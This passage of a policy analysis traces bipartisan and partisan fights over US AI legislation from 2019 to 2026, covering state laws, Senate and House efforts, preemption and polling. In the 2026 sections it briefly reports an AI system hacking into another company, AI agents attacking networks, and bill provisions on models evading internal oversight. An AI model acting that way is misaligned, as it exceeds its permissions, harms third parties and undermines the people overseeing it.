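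| Ozone treaty, 1988 | Agreed | Partly | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| Acid rain law, 1990 | Agreed | Partly | Partly | Present | Partly | Present | Absent | Partly |
| Y2K disclosure act, 1998 | Agreed | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partly | Present |
| Cyber information sharing, 2015 | Agreed | Partly | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partly | Partly |
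| Genetic privacy, 2008 | Agreed | Partly | Present | Partly | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| Opioid treatment, 2016–2018 | Agreed | Partly | Present | Present | Partly | Present | Partly | Present |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Agreed | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Partly |
| Nuclear licensing, 2018–2024 | Agreed | Partly | Partly | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partly |
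| Climate limits, 1997–2010 | Split | Absent | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| Covid-19 restrictions, 2020 | Split | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Present |
| HPV school requirements, 2006–2007 | Split | Partly | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Present |

The doubtful scores rest on these judgments:

- **Party owner.** Ozone and acid rain were environmental issues, and genetic privacy, opioids, Covid-19 and HPV were health issues, all subjects on which voters tended to trust Democrats. Cybersecurity was close to defense, a Republican subject, and Republicans had favored nuclear power for longer. Voters had not yet linked most of these particular problems to a party.
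- **Harm.** Acid rain did most of its damage in the Northeast. The nuclear laws promised benefits more than they prevented harm. The worst effects of climate change were decades away, and Covid-19 struck Democratic cities first.
- **Remedy.** Business groups opposed the genetic privacy bill, but its sponsors had left out life insurance and other coverage that insurers cared about most.
- **Industry.** Utilities with cleaner plants could gain from the acid rain law while those burning high-sulfur coal would pay. The opioid laws asked little of drug companies. Some large corporations wanted a cap on carbon dioxide, though most coal and oil producers did not. During Covid-19, vaccine makers had a product to sell and restaurants had to close.
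- **Sponsor.** John McCain's support for limits on carbon dioxide did not last. Some Republican governors, such as Mike DeWine of Ohio, closed schools early in the pandemic.
- **Salience.** Y2K became much more famous in 1999, after the disclosure act. Data breaches made headlines in 2015 but the information-sharing bill rarely did. The opioid epidemic got heavy coverage, yet few voters called it the country's main problem.
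- **Experts.** Federal research on acid rain gave both sides something to quote. Edward Snowden's disclosures had damaged trust in intelligence officials. The Take It Down Act didn't depend on expert findings, and experts disagreed about how much nuclear safety review was enough. On climate, only about half of Republicans accepted the human cause in 2001.

### What separates the two groups

Trusted experts and harm to both parties' voters do little to explain why some issues split and others kept bipartisan support, because both groups of issues had them to a similar degree. These conditions may still help in other ways. For example, opioid deaths prompted members of both parties to sponsor treatment bills.

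Whether the remedy was acceptable separates the groups best. It was at least partly acceptable in every case of agreement and in none of the splits. This reasoning could be circular, because a remedy might be called acceptable only because people accepted it. Better evidence comes from disputes in which the hazard stayed the same and the remedy changed. House Democrats overwhelmingly opposed the first Y2K lawsuit bill, but most supported a narrower one seven weeks later. Senate Republicans blocked cybersecurity standards in 2012 but voted for information sharing in 2015. Other things also changed between 2012 and 2015, but the Y2K votes were close enough together that there are few other explanations for the shift.

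The hepatitis B vaccine complicates this conclusion. Parents faced the same kind of school requirement for it as for the HPV vaccine, but only the HPV requirement caused an uproar, so whether people accept a remedy can depend on who proposes it and where.

A sponsor in the skeptical party seems useful but not sufficient. All eight agreements had one, but so did the HPV campaign, where Perry could not win over his own party's legislators. Trump also could not persuade many of his own voters to take the COVID-19 vaccine.

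Industry support separates the issues even less reliably. Congress passed the genetic privacy law over the objections of a business coalition, though few companies had much to lose. Merck eagerly funded the campaign, but its money discredited the campaign once reporters found it. DuPont also expected to profit from the ozone treaty, but a president and the Senate were already asking for controls, so there was no need to suspect that the company had bought their support.

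The cases give some support to the idea that low salience helps an issue avoid a partisan split. Three of the six issues that were already famous when the parties took positions split, while none of the five less prominent ones did. The ozone treaty, the acid rain law and the Take It Down Act show that publicity doesn't make a split inevitable. The evidence is weaker for the other prediction, that obscure hazards wait longer for a law. Genetic privacy took 13 years, but acid rain took about a decade despite public attention.

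Low salience, trusted experts and the absence of a party that owns the issue may result from agreement as much as cause it. Sponsors and companies may also join a bill once they expect it to pass. This objection is weaker for the remedy in the Y2K and cybersecurity cases, because the text of the bills changed before the votes did.

### Eleven cases and forty years

There are only eleven cases, but seven conditions could combine in 128 ways even if each were simply present or absent. Changing one or two scores would alter the pattern. The cases are also not a random sample. Eight are included because the parties agreed, and three because they are well-known failures. Using other issues that split, such as gun safety or genetically modified crops, might favor a different condition.

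Hindsight also affects the scores. In early 2020, an observer could reasonably have expected Covid-19 to unite the parties, since it was a sudden outside threat that could kill anyone. Knowing that the parties split can easily influence judgments now about whether the remedy was acceptable or the harm was shared.

The parties have also moved apart on almost every issue since the 1980s, which could produce splits even if the seven conditions had no effect. According to the Breakthrough Institute, politicians appeared in about a third of stories in leading news outlets in the late 1970s and in two-thirds by 2016, so voters now also get party cues on many more subjects.

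General polarization can't fully explain why some issues split the parties, because the opioid laws, the nuclear laws and the Take It Down Act all passed after 2015 with large majorities in both. But among the eight agreements, only the ozone treaty and the acid rain law required a major industry to make expensive changes, and both date from 1990 or earlier. The later laws mostly offered money, legal protection or faster permits, or banned conduct that few companies wanted to defend. Eleven cases are too few to show whether Congress could still pass a costlier law with the right sponsor and design, or whether such agreements became impossible as the parties grew more polarized after the 1980s.

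## What kept AI legislation bipartisan up to 2025?

Democrats and Republicans often worked together on AI between 2019 and 2025, first in state legislatures and then in Congress. They agreed most easily on making AI systems more transparent and on plans that left the details for later. They found it harder to agree on rules against discrimination or on whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI.

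### A survey before ChatGPT

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of state legislators with a close study of four state laws on AI. The survey went by email to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. ChatGPT's release was still almost a year away, so few voters had opinions on AI and neither party's leaders had signaled a clear position to their supporters.

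About 65 percent of the legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96 percent thought AI needed careful management. The gaps between the parties were larger on more specific questions.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
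| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |

Most Republicans wanted some oversight too. About 53 percent preferred that governments monitor AI and offer incentives without formally regulating it, and only 8 percent wanted to let companies regulate themselves. The parties differed most on policing and weapons, which already divided them.

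The survey is better evidence of the large gaps than of the small ones. Only about 2 percent of the legislators replied, and those who did probably care more about AI than their colleagues do. Because about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, a gap of less than roughly 18 points could easily arise by chance, and a real gap of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson and colleagues describe four features of a bill that can set off a party fight, which they call partisan triggers:

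- **Problem definition.** Sponsors can present the same software as unfair to minorities or as too secretive.
- **Policy tool.** A bill can require companies to notify people, or it can ban a product.
- **Stakeholders.** Legislators may hear mainly from professors, or from business groups on one side and civil rights groups on the other.
- **Policy subsystem.** This is the established area of policy that a bill falls under, such as insurance or criminal justice, along with the officials and interest groups who usually work on it.

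Each of these can draw a new subject into an existing dispute between the parties. But AI fits into many areas of policy, so sponsors have some choice. A bill on facial recognition can be about policing, schools or privacy. Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when sponsors pick the area where their bill has the best chance. Critics of pesticides in the 1960s instead took their case to friendlier committees and courts, which changed who would decide rather than what kind of issue it was seen as.

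### Idaho's unanimous law

Some courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime if released before trial. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican in the Idaho House, proposed barring courts from using such a tool unless it was shown to be free of bias. Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democratic state senator, joined him, according to KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment*.

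The bias test met objections in committee. One Republican denied that the tools were racially biased. Defense lawyers, who hoped the software would let more people go home without paying bail, called bias a theoretical problem compared with the real problem of bail. Chaney recalled in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (2019) that users more or less admitted that the tools could not pass the test, so the bill would have eliminated the tools.

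Chaney dropped the test from the bill and kept the other provisions. The final law opened the tools' design and data to public inspection and let defendants see how a tool had calculated their scores. Legislators who disagreed about whether the software was biased could all support letting researchers find out. A lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union also described an earlier lawsuit over software used in Idaho's Medicaid program. That example helped members see the bill as a limit on government computers rather than part of the argument about crime.

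The House first passed the bill 66 to 2, with one member of each party opposed, LegiScan shows. The Senate then passed it 33 to 0, and the final House vote was unanimous, according to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*.

The bill also had help from companies that insure bail, which lose business when courts release people without it. Jacobson and colleagues found that their trade association was central to drafting and amending the bill. Chaney's own account credits a law professor and civil rights groups, and does not mention the bail industry. The foundation behind one widely used tool also supported the bill, although Chaney had expected it to defend its trade secrets.

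### Colorado's party-line law

In 2021 Colorado Democrats proposed to stop insurers from using data or algorithms that unfairly discriminated by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. Insurers would have to test their systems and report the results to the state.

An industry lobbyist told legislators that unfair discrimination was already illegal. The state's insurance commissioner replied that his department lacked the resources to audit insurers' algorithms, according to The Colorado Sun (2021). Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified.

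A Colorado Senate committee approved the bill 4 to 3 on party lines. The full Senate passed it 21 to 14 and the House 41 to 23, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). Democrats held 20 Senate seats, so at least one Republican must have voted yes. Jacobson and colleagues' description of this as a party-line vote is therefore close but not exact.

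The Idaho and Colorado laws don't establish that talking about transparency unites the parties and talking about race divides them, because the laws also differed in other ways. Idaho's law restricted courts, while Colorado's restricted a private industry with many lobbyists. Idaho's sponsor belonged to the party more skeptical of regulation, and Colorado's law came from the other party. Jacobson and colleagues describe Colorado's law as having no enforcement, but according to the legislature's summary, the commissioner can investigate insurers and use their reports in legal action.

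A second Colorado law makes a better comparison, because much the same legislature passed it a year later. It paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools and set rules for their use. The remedy was tougher than the insurance law's, and witnesses again raised racial bias, yet some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one. All six academics who testified supported it. The only opposing witnesses came from a security trade group and Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. Because the bill covered schools as well as police, legislators could treat it as more than another vote on crime.

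That comparison weakens the idea that only mild remedies attract both parties. It also points to an explanation that Jacobson and colleagues give less weight. Idaho's law and the facial recognition law restricted the government, while the insurance law restricted businesses. Republicans who distrust government power can support limits on police software without changing their minds about regulating businesses.

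### Agreement for opposite reasons

Illinois shows how agreement can weaken when legislators return to a subject. In 2019 the state required employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. Hardly anyone objected, and the state's Chamber of Commerce registered its support at one hearing. In 2021 Democrats proposed that employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview also report the race of the people they rejected and hired. A Republican, Keith Wheeler, defended the proposal as "dipping our toe in the water," but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

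Jacobson and colleagues warn that the first vote may have been a "pseudo-consensus." Democrats could support a notice requirement as a first step toward stronger rules, while Republicans could support it because it cost little and might make stronger rules seem unnecessary. One Democrat, Mary Flowers, worried that employers would use the notice as cover for systems that still discriminated. Both parties wanted the 2019 law, but they had never agreed on what should come next.

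The study examined only laws that passed, so it cannot show how often party conflict stopped a bill from passing. Of the 19 AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022, only six imposed any regulation. Most of the others created commissions, encouraged research or helped agencies learn about AI, so the broad agreement of those years was partly an agreement to study AI.

### Congress holds forums and writes reports

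ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI famous, and members of Congress quickly formed partnerships across party lines. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) gives the example of Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, who had disagreed about antitrust bills against technology companies but introduced a bill on AI accountability together. Mehlman and Perault thought the main division was between people who trusted government to write good rules for AI and people who feared that rules would protect large companies from competition. Both groups included Democrats and Republicans.

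The most ambitious plan came from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who later worked together on chatbots. In September 2023 they published a legislative framework that proposed an independent agency to license developers of advanced AI. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the framework's other aims were legal accountability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year.

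Congress never voted on the licensing plan. Two years later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a Department of Energy program for testing advanced AI. The results would help the energy secretary design a permanent evaluation system, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Opposition to a new AI agency was bipartisan too. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, both wanted to give existing agencies more resources instead.

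Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran a separate effort with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds. They held nine private forums with more than 150 experts in the fall of 2023 (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). At the first forum, Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and everyone raised a hand, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. But people who wanted a licensing agency and people who wanted voluntary standards could both say yes.

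In May 2024, the four senators published a "road map" asking Congress to work toward spending at least $32 billion a year on AI. *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024) described this as a three-year total, but Roll Call (2024) called it annual spending and traced the figure to an earlier federal commission. The road map proposed no specific legislation (The Washington Times, 2024), and the senators left the writing of bills to Senate committees.

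The House set up a task force with twelve members from each party, led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Its December 2024 report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). Lieu called the report "only the first step." The task force described several ways for Congress to preempt state laws and recommended a study of preemption (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*). Preemption soon became the most contested question in AI policy.

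These efforts show that members of both parties were willing to learn about AI together, but they are weak evidence that the members would have voted for the same rules. The main AI law that Congress passed in this period, the Take It Down Act, dealt with one narrow harm.

### Trump repeals Biden's order

In October 2023 President Biden acted without Congress, signing an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. These moves gave Republican voters and lawmakers a clear signal of their party's position.

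The Biden and Trump administrations still regulated the government's own use of AI in similar ways. *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares Biden's instructions to federal agencies with those Trump issued in April 2025. Both required agencies to test high-impact systems before using them, keep people in charge of them and publish a list of their AI uses. In 2024 agencies listed more than 1,700 uses, 227 of them high-impact.

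Trump's version dropped a requirement to reduce unequal effects that were not already illegal, which fits the pattern in the states. It also dropped the duty to notify people affected by a high-impact system. Both parties had easily accepted notices in Illinois in 2019, so even a mild remedy can lose bipartisan support.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations to their budget bill, which also cut Medicaid. Reconciliation rules required the measure to deal mainly with the budget, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it. Under his version, states would have to pause their AI rules to get a share of $500 million in new federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure.

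Supporters said companies could not compete with China while following fifty sets of rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Cruz that fifty sets would be very hard to comply with. Microsoft and Meta wanted the pause, as did the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

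The opponents had little in common apart from their opposition. Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from every state. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, describe several of their reasons:

| Opponent | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas | States should be free to make their own laws |
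| Marsha Blackburn, Republican senator from Tennessee | Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations, and states protect children online |
| Maria Cantwell, Democratic senator from Washington | States need their consumer protection laws until Congress writes national rules |
| Megan Garcia and other bereaved parents | Companies could sell dangerous chatbots without consequences |
| AI safety advocates | The industry would escape accountability for its products |

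Cruz tried to win over Blackburn by shortening the pause to five years and exempting some laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. She agreed, then changed her mind and joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1. Every Democrat and 52 of the 53 Republicans voted for it, a party gap of about two points. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote against the amendment.

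The result makes senators look more united than they were. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal after the deal collapsed, and he said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Cruz was guessing about his own proposal, but Jim Steyer, an opponent who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also said that only hours earlier the provision had looked as if it might survive. Republican leaders were trying to finish a tax bill that passed by a single vote, and few senators had any reason to keep backing a side issue that was about to lose.

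The senators had also agreed only on what to reject, as the Senate had in 1997 when it voted 95 to 0 against certain kinds of climate treaty. Sanders wanted to protect states' authority, while the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Cantwell as hoping to work on a new federal framework. A federal law strict enough for Garcia might have been too strict for Blackburn's Republican colleagues. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported that by September a moratorium was "back in play in Congress."

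### California and New York regulate frontier AI

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator behind SB 1047, used their report to write a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

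The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* describes the final vote on SB 53 as bipartisan. The California senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0 in May 2025, with all ten Republicans in favor (California Legislature, 2025). But that version mainly dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing center. The legislature later added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

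The Assembly passed the final version 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). These totals are not broken down by party. If all eight senators who voted no were Republicans, then Republican support in the Senate fell from all ten members to at most two. SB 53 would then be an example of pseudo-consensus within a single year.

New York's legislature, by contrast, passed the RAISE Act, also sponsored by Democrats, in June 2025 by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Republicans held 22 of the 63 Senate seats, so at least 17 of them must have voted yes. The version that passed went further than SB 53 because it would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Most Republican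 senators were evidently willing to support a fairly strict bill, although they gave up little by voting for it because they were too few to block it.

### Trump's order against state laws

In late 2025 Republican leaders in Congress considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, then dropped the idea when members of both parties objected. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and federal agencies to withhold some funds from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

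Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order "neutered" the states and served technology companies at the expense of voters in both parties. They favor regulation, and they cite a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to have a say in AI policy. Their first claim goes too far, because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. California's law stayed in force, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

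The order made it harder for Republicans to treat preemption as an open question. In July they could vote against a pause on state laws without publicly defying the president, but by December he had made overriding those laws his own policy. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override them permanently, but told them to exempt state child safety laws.

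## Is AI becoming a party issue in 2026?

Voters in both parties worried about AI in 2026, Democrats more than Republicans. Party leaders were further apart than their voters. President Trump called the danger a hoax, while leading Democrats wanted federal safety rules. Yet most of the main bills on frontier AI had sponsors from both parties, and some of the disputes that held them up did not follow party lines.

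### What voters told pollsters

AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The parties hardly differed on whether the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about eight in ten adults said it should.

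The parties looked less united in a YouGov poll taken a few days earlier. Fifty-three percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

The party gap is almost the same on the two questions, 22 points on speed and 24 on serious risk. But most Republicans agreed with the statement about speed, and most did not agree with the one about risk, because "very serious" sets a higher bar. If YouGov had also counted people who thought the risks were somewhat serious, the gap could have been smaller without anyone changing their mind. For example, if that had added 33 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans, the totals would be 86 and 77 percent, a gap of 9 points.

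The party gap also depends on what a poll asks about. Hardly anyone wants people to lose control of AI, so questions about human control produce agreement, as with any valence issue. AP-NORC's questions about other priorities divided the parties. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans were more likely to call competing with countries such as China highly important, while Democrats were more likely to say this about limiting environmental harm. A pollster would probably find a wider gap by asking whether to slow AI down even if China caught up than by asking only about speed.

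The most lopsided result is from a Quinnipiac poll, reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Majorities of both parties must have agreed. If Republicans were 30 percent of the sample and made up the entire 9 percent who didn't want guardrails or gave no opinion, 70 percent of Republicans would still have wanted them. But a "guardrail" could be a voluntary promise or a government veto over new models, and the answers don't show which one people had in mind.

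Voters have not settled on a party to trust with AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans, a difference well within the margin of error. The largest group, 39 percent, trusted neither. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but this had not given Democrats a clear advantage.

Both polls came within two weeks of Trump's "hoax" remark on September 14, so his supporters had not had long to hear it. The polls can't show whether the remark changed Republicans' views.

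### An experiment without party labels

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested what people choose when they must weigh one aim against another. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, where the sample was 2,012.

The study was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare pairs of invented proposals whose features vary. For example, one proposal might put safety first and give governments control, while the other puts innovation first and lets technology companies regulate themselves. Analyzing many such choices let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered.

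People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time, 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety and also preferred government control, but they had no clear preference between national and international rules. People on the left and the right did not differ in the kind of regulation they wanted.

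That last finding is weaker evidence about American parties than it seems. The comparison of left and right combined all seven countries, and Americans made up only 14 percent of the sample, so a difference between American liberals and conservatives could have disappeared in the average. The proposals also had no sponsors, so respondents lacked the party cues they would have with a real bill. The experiment suggests that voters had little ideological reason to split over AI safety at the end of 2025, but it did not test whether they would resist a signal from their party.

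### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had several frontier AI proposals to choose from in 2026. Four of them ran into different obstacles.

| Proposal | Sponsors or negotiators | Main requirement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Three House members from each party | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk | Preemption of state laws |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Two Republican senators and one Democrat | Developers design models to prevent catastrophes, and the government can block unsafe ones | The government's powers, and who runs the tests |
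| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | One Republican senator and one Democrat | The Energy Department tests advanced AI | Party leaders did not schedule a vote |
| Warner bill | Democratic senators | A new federal board sets binding safety standards | A Republican objection to the board's power and to leaving state laws in place |

### The House bill and state laws

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had helped lead the House task force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's safety rules would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each would have to publish how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50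 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to explain how it handles the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

In return, for three years states could not regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. California could no longer require developers to publish summaries of their training data, for example. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

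The bill's preemption of state laws turned some natural allies against it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would make the minimum set by state laws a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's bipartisanship and its attention to loss of control, but said that states had already done far more to protect children and consumers. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

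The sponsors could not easily drop preemption, because Trump and the Republican committee leaders wanted it. Makers of plastic microbeads had accepted a national ban partly to escape conflicting state rules, and the Obernolte–Trahan bill offered AI companies a similar bargain. But the microbead ban was at least as strict as what most states had done, while critics thought the AI bill would remove more protection than it added.

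States kept legislating in the meantime. California had enacted two more AI safety laws by early September, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). One provides for independent organizations to assess new frontier models from 2028, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors. Each new state law gives companies more reason to want federal preemption and the law's supporters more to lose from it.

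The dispute did not follow party lines neatly. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, though some Democrats disliked the bill. Trahan told a conference that it should "just be the start".

### The Senate talks

Senate Republicans first tried to move AI legislation in July. According to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026), Trump reportedly met some of them on July 20 to discuss a package that included the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, when both chambers planned to work on only 33 more days that year. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, canceled an AI markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

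Two events then made AI safety urgent. In July an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. In September Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. People involved in the talks told reporters that his resignation was a large part of why Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a safety bill.

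On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they disagreed over how far to go.

The terms under discussion in the Senate were stricter than those in the House bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters account based on congressional aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

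The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models. Klobuchar said developers must work with government experts to verify and test the models. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. She wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Klobuchar and two Republicans might therefore have had trouble winning the other Democratic votes a deal needed.

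By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

Several senators blamed a lack of time. By September 16, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had already described the chance to act before the midterms as almost gone. But the Senate had quickly approved mandatory reporting of cyberattacks in 2022, when nobody objected. The lack of time mattered in September 2026 mainly because the negotiators still disagreed about the bill.

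### One objection and one White House meeting

On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different safety bill by unanimous consent. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and empower it to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

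Cruz objected, which was enough to stop it. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He said that federal standards had to deal with the growing "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI as a race with China. His objections to Warner's bill covered enforcement and preemption, which had also troubled the bipartisan efforts.

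That day Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement at the White House. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed steps for doing so. It said that turning those steps into law might make sense "over time". When reporters asked Speaker Mike Johnson about legislation, he pointed to the industry's principles and did not commit to writing a bill. The statement gave Republicans who opposed new rules an alternative to offer.

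Some industry leaders had asked for more than that. OpenAI had lobbied Congress earlier in September for mandatory national safety requirements. Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had called for more government oversight. A bill's supporters could therefore claim some industry backing, though the companies might have opposed particular terms.

### Hawley and Blumenthal ask for a vote

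In mid-September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their 2025 bill on testing advanced AI, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger to computer networks, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

The immediate obstacle was control of the schedule. Thune, who decides what reaches the Senate floor, was working on his own bill. Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

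Hawley said that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that the bill would "put a little more process around it". Trump, who opposed new restrictions on AI companies, was not persuaded. The genetic privacy bill had met similar opposition from House leaders.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also proposed a "kill switch" that month that would let people shut down powerful models, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a similar measure in the Senate. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators expected none of the AI bills to move soon.

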